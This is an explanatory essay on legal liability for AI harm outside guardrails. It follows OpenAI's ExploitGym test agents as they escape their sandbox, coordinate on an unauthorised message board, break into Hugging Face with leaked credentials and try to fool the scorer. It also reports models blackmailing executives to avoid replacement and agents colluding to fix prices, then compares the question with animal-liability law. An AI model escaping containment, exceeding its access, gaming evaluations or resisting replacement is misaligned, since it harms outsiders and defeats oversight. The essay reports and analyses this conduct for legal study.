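# Who should pay when an AI system causes harm outside its guardrails

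## What it means for an AI system to act outside its guardrails, and who might answer for it

Guardrails are the limits people set on an AI system's behaviour through training, instructions, restricted permissions or technical barriers. AI systems sometimes cross these limits and cause damage that nobody asked for. The cost then falls on the person harmed or on whoever a court or statute makes liable for the system. There is no settled answer on who should bear it, partly because liability rules were developed for people, animals and manufactured goods, and lawyers disagree about which of these an AI system most resembles. The question became urgent in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

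### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tested how well several of its models could attack computer systems. A research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 exercises. In each, the model must break into a given piece of software through a given weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. To measure what the models could do at their worst, OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards in its public products and relied on isolation instead. Each model worked as an AI agent (a system that takes actions with software tools over many steps) inside a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately.

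The isolation failed on 8 July, when agents found a previously unknown flaw in an internal OpenAI service and used it to reach the public internet. They began looking for material connected with their exercises and inferred that Hugging Face might hold some. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the web, and from 11 to 13 July agents used credentials and further flaws to get into the company's live systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

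Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company announced the intrusion on 16 July and said it had gone to law enforcement. It had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets, but it still had to close the entry points, rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. An alarm went off inside OpenAI only on 19 July. OpenAI's staff connected the two events the next day, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) said publicly that its models were responsible. A week later it added that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other online services.

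METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research placed three people inside OpenAI for six days to study the agents' records. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had found a way to write to one another on a message board that nobody had authorised. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators looked almost entirely at the period from 7 to 13 July, and they left much of the reading to AI tools that they call often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR took no fee and stated that any important redaction is marked in the text.

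In July OpenAI thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. From the records, METR concludes that they mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, and their notes show that they assumed the scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag honestly. OpenAI's own version of the scorer made no such check, as OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the break-in gained the agents nothing on the test.

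OpenAI calls the models' actions unintended, says that no human directed them, and describes the incident as a "warning shot". On the day OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But OpenAI has also published facts that bear on its own conduct. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, during training. On 27 June an alert led security staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, while the leaders responsible for the response still did not know that the message board existed. OpenAI's software for monitoring its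 models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. These facts matter mainly to people who think that whether OpenAI should pay depends on whether it took reasonable care.

### Three ways of leaving the guardrails

Journalists and lawyers soon described the breach in phrases such as AI "going rogue" or, in Stan's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* (2026), an agent that "breaks its leash". These phrases conflate three kinds of conduct that a court would probably want to distinguish.

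A system may break an explicit rule. *AI and the Law* (2025), from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes an experiment in which a developer gave 16 models access to email in a fictional company, then told them that the company would replace them or change its aims. Some blackmailed fictional executives or leaked secrets to competitors, even where their instructions expressly forbade it. At OpenAI, the rule against using the internet was more a barrier than a written instruction, and the agents got around the barrier. An explicit rule is a precaution, so it counts as care by the owner, but it is also fairly good evidence that the owner had the danger in mind.

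The system may also do something that no rule covered. The Law Commission imagines two competing firms whose AI agents deal with each other and fix prices without either firm knowing. Neither firm told its agent to collude, and quite possibly neither thought to forbid it. OpenAI's first message board began in a similar way. In May, agents started leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. They used credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing software, and didn't break into anything. OpenAI intended these agents to stay apart, but nothing in the store stopped them from leaving notes. Whether they crossed a guardrail depends on whether an intention counts as one when nobody has turned it into an instruction or a barrier.

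Finally, the system may pursue the goal its owner gave it by a harmful route, like a courier who drives along the pavement because the boss insists on delivery by noon. Nearly all the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still trying to pass the test. BTO's *When AI goes rogue*, a law firm's note, ends with the question of who should bear responsibility "when a machine pursues a human-set goal in an unexpected and harmful way". The owner can say that it never wanted the harm, but it would find it harder to deny any connection to the conduct, because it set the goal.

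The breach contained all three, sometimes within a single agent's run. In its written reasoning, one agent noted that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential was "potentially outside intended scope", and weighed that against the goal of finding a solution. Another wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure and paused, then went ahead after a different agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents read the message board, called what was happening unethical, and declined to take part. Such passages make it hard to argue that the limits were too obscure for the system to take into account. However, a model generates them on the way to its next action, and they do not prove a guilty mind in the legal sense.

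### Why a trained system does things nobody programmed

For much of the twentieth century, the people who built an AI system also wrote its rules. The same input gave the same output, and if the program did something harmful, a programmer could in principle find the line of code responsible. As the Law Commission explains, modern systems instead learn their behaviour from data during training, so nobody writes it down.

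Reinforcement learning is the form of training that matters most here. The model attempts a task many times, and a scorer marks each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make what it did in high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer usually checks the result and little of how the model reached it, so if a shortcut earns a high score, training strengthens the shortcut. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI describes a well-known early case in which a program played a boat-racing game. The designers wanted it to finish the race but rewarded it for hitting targets. It learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing, though no one had programmed it to do so.

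OpenAI's investigators found a more elaborate version of the boat race in a training run that went into the prototype. The model increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and probed the limits of its tools, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this may have made the prototype readier to use similar methods in the July test. Persistence also contributed, because the agents rarely gave up and some tried increasingly risky things as they spent more effort on reasoning. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. METR adds that many of the agents had impossible exercises, though ExploitGym's designers had not intended this. OpenAI also believes that the unauthorised messaging grew out of training in which agents were allowed to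 work in teams.

The developer's training produced the tendency, but no employee chose the act, and even experts struggle to explain why a large model produced one output rather than another. The tendency also depends on how the model is set up. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often the model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym exercises, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. A model that is dangerous in one setup may be much less dangerous in another, so whoever chooses the setup has a good deal of control over the risk.

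### Developer, deployer and user

That is one reason why "owner" is an imprecise word. It is shorthand for whoever must answer for an AI system, but nobody owns a model in quite the way a person owns a dog, and at least three parties could be called the owner. The developer is the company that trains or builds the model. The deployer is the business or person that uses the system in a product or for a task. The user gives the system its task.

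Suppose a travel firm builds a booking assistant on a model rented from an AI company, and a customer asks the assistant for a week in Lisbon on a tight budget. The AI company is the developer, the travel firm is the deployer and the customer is the user. If the assistant finds no cheap rooms and pays for one with a stranger's loyalty points, each of the three can plausibly blame the other two. Real supply chains can be longer. The Law Commission's list includes firms that prepare training data, firms that train a finished model further for a special purpose, and firms that package and sell the result. The Commission says it is currently unclear what duties each of them owes to an injured outsider.

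OpenAI filled all three roles in the Hugging Face breach, since it trained the models, deployed them and set the task. The choice of defendant is therefore unusually simple, but BTO points out that questions may also arise about other parties, such as a host without proper controls or a third party that left systems or credentials exposed.

The word "agent" also has two meanings here. An AI agent is software that acts, while a legal agent is a person authorised to act on behalf of someone else, the principal. When a shop manager orders stock as the owner's agent, for example, the owner has to pay the supplier. Calling software an agent does not give it that legal status. In the UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), a barrister asks, among other questions about the breach, whether an AI agent could nevertheless be "an agent in law of its owner", which is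 part of the wider question of when one party answers for another's acts.

### The rules under which someone might pay

Most people harmed by an AI system acting outside its guardrails will have no contract with the people behind it, so they will have to rely on tort. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. For example, a cyclist hit by a careless driver can claim damages without having a contract with the driver. The cyclist must prove that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities.

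Lawyers turn first to the tort of negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused harm of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen. A supermarket that leaves oil on the floor for an hour is likely to be liable to a shopper who slips on it. It probably isn't liable if the staff check the aisles often and the bottle broke thirty seconds before the fall. In a harder example from the Law Commission, a rigorously tested household robot injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can discover why. A court could well find the injury foreseeable, because even a very small risk can be. But if the makers took every reasonable precaution, they breached no duty, and the family recovers nothing in negligence.

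Under strict liability, the makers of an AI system would have to pay for the harm it caused even if they had taken reasonable care. In much of the United States, a firm that blasts rock with explosives must pay if it cracks a neighbour's wall, however carefully it set the charges. The neighbour still has to prove that the blasting caused the crack.

Under product liability, the makers and sellers of a product are liable for harm caused by a defect in it. If faulty wiring in a toaster starts a kitchen fire, the householder can claim against the manufacturer without finding out which worker or manager was careless. But the householder must show that the toaster was defective, and the fire alone may not be enough to prove this. One purpose of the European rules, which date from the 1980s, was to place responsibility on those in the supply chain best able to reduce the harm and insure against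 it.

Vicarious liability, lastly, is liability for someone else's wrong because of one's relation to them. A courier firm pays when its driver carelessly hits a parked car on a delivery round, even if the firm hired and trained the driver well. AI systems increasingly do the work of employees, but according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool, because the doctrine requires another legal person who is liable in the first place. The taskforce, an industry-led group, addressed the question in a July 2026 statement on AI and English law. The statement does not bind any court, but Whittaker, writing for the law firm Burges Salmon, notes that courts have often cited the group's earlier ones. An employer can still be vicariously liable for a member of staff who uses AI carelessly. Some duties,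 such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely, remain with the party that owes them no matter what help it uses, so a hospital would probably be liable for harm that its AI caused even if it had been careful in adopting it.

### Why the system itself cannot pay

The taskforce's reasoning rests on the fact that a claimant can sue only a legal person, meaning a human being or a body, such as a company, that the law allows to own property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name. An AI system can do none of these things, so no one can sue or prosecute it, and it has no assets from which to pay damages. After the breach, OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access to it. These measures may have improved safety, but they did not compensate Hugging Face for the machines it had to rebuild.

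Legislatures could give AI systems legal personality, because it is a human invention. The Law Commission mentions temples in India and a river in New Zealand that have a form of it. In 2017 the European Parliament raised the idea of a new legal status for robots, but a group of experts objected in an open letter and nothing further came of it. Claimants could always sue an AI system that had legal personality. In practice, though, somebody would have to provide the system with money, and a developer might avoid paying for accidents by placing its riskiest system in a separate legal person with no money.

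The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, has proposed a model bill for the United States under which an AI would not be a legal person and "acted on its own" would never be a defence. The bill would apply only to developers of the most advanced models and would impose strict liability on them only for catastrophic harm.

If the system cannot pay and nobody else has to, the victim bears the loss. Lawyers call this a liability gap. The Law Commission notes that such a gap is not necessarily a fault in the law, nor unique to AI, since people already suffer plenty of harm for which no one is liable. Anyone who objects to the gap needs a reason why this particular loss should move from the victim to somebody else, and the competing views about AI systems differ on what that reason is.

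People who compare an AI system to an animal argue that a keeper is liable for what the animal does by instinct, even though nobody commanded it. They must show that a trained model's unplanned behaviour resembles instinct in the respects that led courts to hold keepers liable. Anyone who would treat AI like explosives must explain which uses are dangerous enough, since most people use these systems for low-risk tasks such as drafting letters. Anyone who relies on the law of agency must deal with the fact that the supposed agent is not a person. In product liability, it is hard to identify the defect in a model that did, on a larger scale, the kind of thing its training had rewarded. A negligence claim depends on what a careful company would have done differently, and on whether an outsider could find the evidence to prove it. Anyone who would excuse the owner because the AI acted on its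 own must explain why the loss should then stay with Hugging Face, which neither built the models nor chose to run the test.

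## How the law treats harm done by animals acting on instinct

The comparison between AI systems and animals draws on one of the oldest parts of tort law. Courts were deciding who pays for a bite or a trampled field long before they had a general law of negligence, and they never settled on one answer. The fact that an animal acted as its kind always does can make its keeper liable in some cases and excuse the keeper in others.

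### Wild animals and tame ones

Under the old common-law rule of *scienter* (Latin for "knowingly"), a keeper who knew that an animal was savage and kept it anyway had to pay for the harm it did. The NSW Law Reform Commission's *Report 8* traces the rule to medieval judges, who used it as a practical test of fault before the modern idea of negligence existed. From about the seventeenth century, judges divided all animals into wild and tame. They presumed that a wild animal was dangerous and that its keeper knew this, and they would hear no evidence to the contrary. If the animal was tame, the injured person had to prove that this particular animal had a vicious tendency and that the keeper knew of it. Once the rule applied, the keeper had to pay even if they had fenced the animal in carefully.

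A dog that snarls at everyone who passes may give its keeper enough warning to satisfy the rule for tame animals even if it has never bitten anyone, although people sometimes call the rule "one free bite". A family member's knowledge could also count as the keeper's. In the textbook chapter *Liability for animals*, Mulheron (2016) mentions a father who was liable because his nine-year-old daughter knew what the animal was like.

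Judges have classed elephants, bears, zebras and monkeys as wild, and cats, cattle, bees and camels as tame. The camel's classification comes from *McQuaker v Goddard*, a 1940 case in which a camel crushed a zoo visitor's hand in its teeth while he was feeding it apples. Experts testified that camels everywhere carry loads for people and have no natural tendency to bite them. The court therefore classed the camel as domestic, and since the zoo did not know that this one had ever bitten anybody, the visitor lost.

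American courts kept the same division. It is usually stated as in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars. The Restatement does not bind courts, but they often follow it. Under section 22, reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's teaching handout *Strict Liability*, the owner or possessor of a wild animal is strictly liable for the physical harm it causes. An animal counts as wild if it belongs to a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. Section 22 does not cover toads, because they are not domesticated but are unlikely to injure anyone. In California, judges instruct juries that keepers of wild animals are responsible "no matter how carefully they guard or restrain their animals", according to Justia's *CACI No. 461. Strict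 Liability for Injury Caused by Wild Animal* (2003).

Section 23 covers the rest. The owner or possessor is strictly liable if he knows or has reason to know that the animal has a dangerous tendency abnormal for its category, and the harm comes from that tendency. For example, a man who knows his dog bites is strictly liable if it bites the postman. But if the postman trips over the dog while it is asleep on the step, the postman has to prove negligence, because the dog's tendency to bite did not cause the injury.

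Many American legislatures thought this too generous to dog owners. *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* (Simons, 2009) notes that statutes in about half of US jurisdictions make owners strictly liable for dog bites, even if the dog had always been peaceable. In those places, a known propensity can still matter for other animals and other injuries.

### A ram that behaved like a ram

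The effect of section 23 depends heavily on the words "abnormal for the animal's category". The Washington State Court of Appeals considered them in *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015). Jay Rhodes, an 82-year-old farmer, let his friend Rodney MacHugh keep sheep on his land. MacHugh had bought a new ram, choosing the friendliest of three bottle-raised by the seller, and for about a month Rhodes petted it. Then MacHugh put some ewes in the pasture. When Rhodes went to turn on his sprinklers, the ram knocked him down and butted him for as much as half an hour, until a neighbour distracted it. Rhodes had a concussion, five broken ribs and a broken sternum and shoulder, and he spent 16 days in hospital.

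Rhodes refused to accuse his friend of carelessness and argued instead that the owner of any ram should be strictly liable, since everyone knows that rams are dangerous. A comment to section 23 gave him some support. It suggests that courts might one day treat a particular sex or breed as dangerous if it is much worse than the species as a whole. The court declined to do this for rams because aggression is normal for them. The judges quoted the earlier Restatement's view that the temper of bulls, stallions and rams is inseparable from their use in breeding. They added that a keeper must take more care with a ram than with a ewe, so a careless owner would still have to pay. The owner in this case had not been careless, so Rhodes recovered nothing.

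### Section 2 of the Animals Act 1971

In England and Wales, Parliament replaced the old rules with the *Animals Act 1971*. Section 2 keeps two classes of animal but separates them differently. A "dangerous species" is one that people do not commonly domesticate in the British Islands, and whose adults are normally likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or likely to do severe damage if they do any at all. A camel would now probably count as dangerous, because camels are commonly domesticated elsewhere but not in the British Islands. Under section 2(1), the keeper of such an animal is liable for any damage it causes, even if he took care and did not realise it was dangerous.

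The keeper is whoever owns or possesses the animal, so one animal can have two keepers, such as an owner and a stable. If a child under 16 owns the animal, the head of the household is a keeper too. Someone who loses an animal remains its keeper until another person takes it on, so an owner cannot avoid liability on the grounds that the animal had escaped.

Most accidents involve horses, dogs and cattle, which come under section 2(2). The keeper is strictly liable under that section only if the injured person proves three conditions.

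Condition (a) is met if the damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or if any damage it did cause was likely to be severe. Judges read "likely" as "reasonably to be expected", which is a lower standard than "more likely than not". A horse or a bull mastiff will often meet the condition because any injury it causes is likely to be severe, even if it has never hurt anyone before.

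Under condition (b), the danger must come from characteristics that are "not normally found in animals of the same species", or are not normally found in them "except at particular times or in particular circumstances". The dog in *Kite v Napp* had a habit of attacking people who carried handbags, which is not normal for dogs at any time. A cow that is aggressive because she has a calf beside her fits the second description, since cows are not generally aggressive but often are when they have calves.

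Condition (c) requires that the keeper, an employee in charge of the animal, or a child keeper in the household actually knew of the characteristic. It is not enough that the keeper ought to have known, so this condition is harder for the injured person to meet than section 23 of the Restatement, which requires only "reason to know". But English judges accept knowledge of how the species behaves in place of knowledge of the individual animal. In *Welsh v Stokes*, a docile horse with no history of rearing reared on a road and fell on a 17-year-old trainee. The owner of the yard was still liable, because experienced horse people know that horses can rear when a rider cannot get them to go forward.

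### The horses that bolted

The argument over condition (b) reached the House of Lords in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), after an accident in Devon. Shortly after midnight in August 1996, Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home from the hotel he managed when a horse ran across the dual carriageway and crashed into his car, seriously injuring him. The horse belonged to Andrew and Susan Henley, who kept three horses in a field about a mile away. Something had terrified all three, though nobody found out what. They had pushed over an electric wire fence and a wooden one, trampled through tall bracken, and fled up a track and along a minor road to the main road.

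Mr Mirvahedy first claimed that the Henleys had been negligent in fencing the field. The trial judge rejected that claim, and Mr Mirvahedy did not appeal against that finding. So when the case reached the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, nobody had shown that the Henleys, who owned the horses, had been careless. Nobody there disputed conditions (a) and (c) either. The remaining question was whether the horses had shown an unusual characteristic, given that any sufficiently frightened horse will bolt, ignore obstacles and keep running.

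Earlier courts had read condition (b) in two ways, which lawyers call *Cummings* and *Breedon* after the cases they come from (*Bodey v Hall*, a judgment published by the National Archives). On the *Breedon* reading, the keeper is not strictly liable if the animal behaved as others of its species would have in the same circumstances. On the *Cummings* reading, the keeper is liable if the species shows the dangerous trait only in special circumstances and those circumstances arose. The Henleys would be strictly liable only on the *Cummings* reading.

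The Henleys lost by three votes to two, with Lords Nicholls, Hobhouse and Walker in the majority and Lords Slynn and Scott dissenting. Lord Hobhouse's explanation is probably the clearest. Section 2(2) rests on the assumption that domestic animals are not normally dangerous, and condition (b) covers the cases where that assumption is false. These include an animal that is worse than others of its kind and an ordinary animal that has become dangerous because of what is happening to it. Horses do not normally bolt in a mindless panic, and they are likely to cause severe damage in this way only when they do. On this view the Henleys were liable even though their horses had behaved as terrified horses normally do.

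Lord Nicholls acknowledged respectable policy arguments on both sides. Someone who chooses to keep an animal, knowing that it can be dangerous in some circumstances, might reasonably bear the risk. It is also reasonable to expect everyone to put up with the ordinary habits of common animals as part of everyday life. He thought that Parliament had already made the choice and that the judges' task was only to interpret the statute.

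On the majority's reading, condition (b) excludes little, because almost any behaviour happens at some particular time and in some particular circumstance. The trial judge had made this objection, and Lord Nicholls conceded that the condition would be met in most cases where an animal's dangerous behaviour caused the harm. The one exception he found was a cow that stumbles and falls on somebody. The injury may well be severe, but the danger comes from the cow's weight, which is not limited to particular times or circumstances.

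This exception mattered in the High Court case *Sofia Schoultz v Vicki Ball & Ors* (2022), in which an 18-year-old suffered a severe brain injury when her taxi hit a mare on the A3. After hearing from experts in collisions and horse behaviour, the judge concluded that the mare had wandered calmly out of her field and was standing still, or nearly so, when the taxi struck her. The danger therefore came from her size and where she was standing, so the owner was not liable under the Act. If she had been panicking, the owner would very likely have been liable. Compensation for a brain injury therefore depended on the horse's state of mind, which seems odd but follows from a rule that makes keepers pay for dangerous behaviour and not for every accident involving an animal.

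It can also be hard to prove what the animal was reacting to. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving things 256* (2025) reports the case of a rider who fell when a horse swerved on the gallops. The judge found only that the horse had seen or heard something, or thought it had, and said that a more specific finding would claim too much certainty. The rider's claim under the Act failed.

Judges have complained about section 2(2) for half a century, and one appeal judge called it "grotesque". A government consultation in 2009 led to no change. Lord Scott, dissenting in *Mirvahedy*, thought that a keeper should be strictly liable only for abnormal characteristics he knew about, and that harm from normal behaviour belonged to the law of negligence. He also pointed out that a novice who knows nothing about horses is more likely to escape liability under condition (c) than a professional. The drafting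 history does not settle which reading is right. The Law Commission's 1967 draft, set out in the Court of Appeal's *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2001), required that the animal have dangerous characteristics and that its keeper know of them, with no separate condition about what is normal for the species. Condition (b) was added as the bill went through Parliament. Later appeal judges have found Lord Scott's view attractive, but the majority's reading is still the law.

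In England, Mr Rhodes would have had a good argument under condition (b) if he could show that rams turn aggressive mainly when they are with ewes. MacHugh had bred sheep for more than thirty years and could hardly have denied knowing this.

### Roman and German law

Roman jurists, like the *Breedon* judges, cared whether the animal had departed from the nature of its kind. The action for *pauperies*, which goes back to the Twelve Tables of about 450 BC, made the owner of a four-footed animal liable for harm it did of its own accord. The jurist Ulpian explained that an animal cannot commit a wrong, because it has no reason. The injured person therefore did not have to prove fault, but did have to show that the animal had acted against its nature. A horse that lashed out from sheer wildness met this test, since horses are supposed to be tame. If a horse kicked because someone had hurt it,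 it had not acted against its nature, and the injured person's claim was against whoever had hurt the horse.

A bear is savage by nature, so *pauperies* did not cover it. Ulpian added that an escaped bear had no owner to sue, whereas under the English rule a keeper remains the keeper after an escape. A separate Roman edict, however, penalised anyone who kept dangerous beasts near a public road. The Henleys might well have won in Rome, because horses that flee from something terrifying are acting according to their nature.

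An owner who lost a *pauperies* claim could either pay for the damage or hand over the animal, so the most the owner could lose was the animal. A farmer whose old mule crippled a neighbour could give him the mule and owe nothing more, even though this left the neighbour poorly compensated. South African courts still hear *pauperies* claims, but owners there can no longer avoid paying by surrendering the animal.

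Section 833 of the German Civil Code starts from a broader rule, that a keeper must pay if an animal kills or injures a person or damages property. The rule covers both wild and tame animals, and the keeper need not have known of any dangerous tendency. German courts also require the harm to come from the danger peculiar to animals, which they find in the unpredictability of creatures that move by their own will. A horse that shies into a cyclist is a standard example. Harm from a cat that someone throws at another person does not qualify, because the cat's unpredictability did not cause it. The courts used to exclude behaviour that merely followed an animal's nature, such as mating, but the Federal Court of Justice abandoned that limit in 1976, so natural behaviour is no longer a defence in itself.

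The exception is for working animals. Since 1908, the keeper of a domestic animal that serves his profession, business or livelihood has escaped liability if he can prove that he supervised it with proper care, or that the harm would have happened anyway. A farmer can rely on this when his dairy cow gets loose, but the owner of a pet dog cannot. The legislature wanted to protect farmers, but it kept them liable for carelessness and put the burden of proof on them.

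### Why the tiger's keeper pays and the cat's owner does not

If a tiger mauls someone, its keeper cannot argue in defence that tigers are naturally dangerous, because that danger is the reason the law holds keepers liable. But a similar defence succeeded in *Buckle v Holmes* (1926), where a cat strayed onto a neighbour's land and killed thirteen pigeons and two bantams. The English Court of Appeal held that the owner did not have to pay, because the cat had only followed the ordinary instincts of cats and had no special vice that its owner knew of.

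The tiger and the cat were both hunting by instinct, but courts judge them against different animals. A tiger is plainly more dangerous than the animals people ordinarily live among, while a cat is no worse than other cats. An animal's nature therefore counts against the keeper when its species brings an unusual danger into the neighbourhood, and in the keeper's favour when the neighbourhood has long accepted the species.

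Simons examines the Restatement's reasons for drawing the line there. One is that the risks from ordinary pets are roughly mutual. Many households have a dog or a cat, and each puts up with the others' animals, whereas the few people who own tigers impose a danger that nobody imposes on them in return. Another is that the owner of an unusual animal gets a benefit that the victim does not share. A third, economic reason is that courts are not good at deciding whether it was careless to keep a tiger at all, but a keeper who must pay for every injury has to consider that himself.

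Simons finds these reasons sensible but thinks they would also support results that the rules reject. A tiger might give its owner companionship just as a spaniel does. And if a spaniel that has always been gentle bites a passer-by, it hurts someone who got none of the benefit of keeping it. Many American state legislatures have made owners pay for such bites, which suggests that the common law's tolerance of ordinary pets is open to question. Germany's exception for working animals is also hard to reconcile with the argument from benefit, since it gives the more lenient rule to people who make money from their animals.

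The English statute is no more consistent. Under section 3 of the Animals Act, the keeper of a dog that kills livestock is strictly liable, and the claimant need not prove that the dog had an unusual characteristic or that the keeper knew of one. Livestock includes domestic fowl and pigeons, so if a dog had killed the birds in *Buckle v Holmes*, its keeper would now have to pay for them. With a cat, the neighbour would have to satisfy section 2(2) by arguing that cats are dangerous to birds only in particular circumstances, when birds are nearby. After *Mirvahedy* that argument has some chance, but a court might well answer that the urge to hunt is normal in cats all the time.

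### Defences and limits

Section 5 of the Animals Act sets out exceptions to strict liability. A keeper is not liable for damage that is wholly the injured person's own fault, and is not liable under section 2 if that person voluntarily accepted the risk. If the victim was only partly at fault, the court reduces the damages. An employee who runs a risk that goes with the job does not count as accepting it voluntarily, so a groom does not lose a claim by agreeing to work with horses. A trespasser cannot recover under section 2 for harm done by an animal kept on the premises, unless it was kept there as a guard and keeping it for that purpose was unreasonable. Section 5 contains no defence for a keeper whose animal got out because a stranger opened the gate.

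In the United States, it matters more why the victim was near the animal. Section 24(a) of the Restatement removes strict liability when the victim approaches or makes contact with the animal to benefit from doing so. If a lion escapes from a zoo and injures a neighbour, the zoo is strictly liable to the neighbour, but a visitor who paid to see the lion has to prove negligence. So do vets, groomers and people who hire a horse to ride. English riders, by contrast, can and often do sue under the Act. In *Flack v Hudson*, the estate of a woman who had been exercising someone else's horse could sue the owner even though she was also the horse's keeper. But the defence of accepted risk can defeat such claims, as it did in *Turnbull v Warrener*, where an experienced rider fell while trying out a new bridle.

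Section 23 of the Restatement and section 2(2) of the Animals Act also require that the harm result from the dangerous tendency that makes the keeper liable. American courts apply a similar limit to wild animals. The Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003), a set of jury instructions, refers to injury caused by a dangerous propensity that is characteristic of such an animal, or one that its possessor has reason to know of. The earlier Restatement gives the example of a bear that escapes and falls asleep on a road at night. If a careful motorist runs into it and is hurt, the keeper is not strictly liable, because being an obstacle is not what makes bears dangerous. Section 2(1) of the Animals Act is worded to cover "any damage" that an animal of a dangerous species causes, so an English motorist who hit the bear would have a much better claim.

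Liability also depends on the kind of loss. Sections 22 and 23 of the Restatement cover physical harm, meaning injury to people and damage to tangible property. The English Act expressly covers death, disease and impairment of a person's mental condition, and Mulheron adds damage to property and the financial loss that follows from it, such as a farmer's lost income when straying animals ruin a crop. A shopkeeper who loses a day's trade because the police have closed the street to catch an escaped tiger would find it much harder to recover that loss, since the tiger has injured nobody in the shop and damaged nothing in it.

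## The argument that an AI's unexpected behaviour is like an instinct

Nobody tells a dog to bite the postman, and nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. People who compare AI systems to animals think both cases should end with the keeper paying. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The keeper chose to keep something that acts by itself.
2. Its tendencies come from the way people bred or trained it, and not from any order.
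3. The keeper gains from it and is able to restrain it.
4. So the keeper should pay for the harm it does unbidden.

The keeper of an AI system could be its developer, deployer or user, and the premises fit some of them better than others.

Choice matters because an object cannot pay for the harm it causes. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025), when an object such as a car or a pet dog does damage, modern law either traces the harm to a person or treats it as an act of God. The law also classes AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on the matter. Unlike a lightning strike, the test happened because somebody at OpenAI decided to run it, and they could have decided not to.

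The premise about tendencies applies even when the keeper never wanted the harm. A collie that chases cyclists is doing roughly what breeders selected collies to do, even if its owner wishes it wouldn't. Shrestha, in *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?*, distinguishes harms caused by human design, such as a flaw in the code, from those caused by an AI's own judgment, which people influenced but did not design. OpenAI's prototype looks like an example of the second kind, because its training reinforced a habit of looking for shortcuts but no engineer instructed it to attack another company.

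The reason for moving the loss to the keeper is that the keeper benefits and can exercise restraint. OpenAI ran the test to learn what its models could do, while Hugging Face had to pay for repairs. OpenAI also controlled the sandbox, the monitoring and the off switch. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) treats such control as a condition of strict liability in general, which the law imposes on people who create a danger that is likely to cause harm and that they can control. A user who types a request into a rented assistant has much less control.

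Under this argument, owners would be liable in more cases than they are under most animal law. The owner of the cat in *Buckle v Holmes* chose to keep it, presumably enjoyed its company and could have shut it indoors. The cat was acting on instinct when it killed the pigeons, yet the owner did not have to pay for them. Germany's rule for pets comes closest to adopting the whole argument. English and American courts generally require either an unusually dangerous kind of animal or a keeper who knew of a dangerous tendency. Anyone who wants to apply their rules to an AI system has to show that one of these conditions is met.

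### Who has made the comparison

In 2009 Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu proposed an early version of the argument, a framework called "Robots as Animals" for machines that act partly by themselves. It stopped short of strict liability. The legal philosopher John Danaher quotes their rule in his blog post *Are robots like animals?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019). The rule makes the owner liable for "negligent supervision" of the machine, like the owner of a domesticated animal. Suppose a hotel's delivery robot knocks down a guest. The hotel would have to pay if the guest proved that it had carelessly let the robot loose in a crowded lobby, but probably wouldn't if no careful supervisor could have prevented the collision.

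A year later, Kelley, Schaerer and colleagues (2010), in *Liability in Robotics*, distinguished dangerous robots from safe ones, compared the dangerous ones to dangerous dogs, and suggested that bans or restrictions might be appropriate. Such rules would apply before anyone got hurt, by limiting which robots people may keep.

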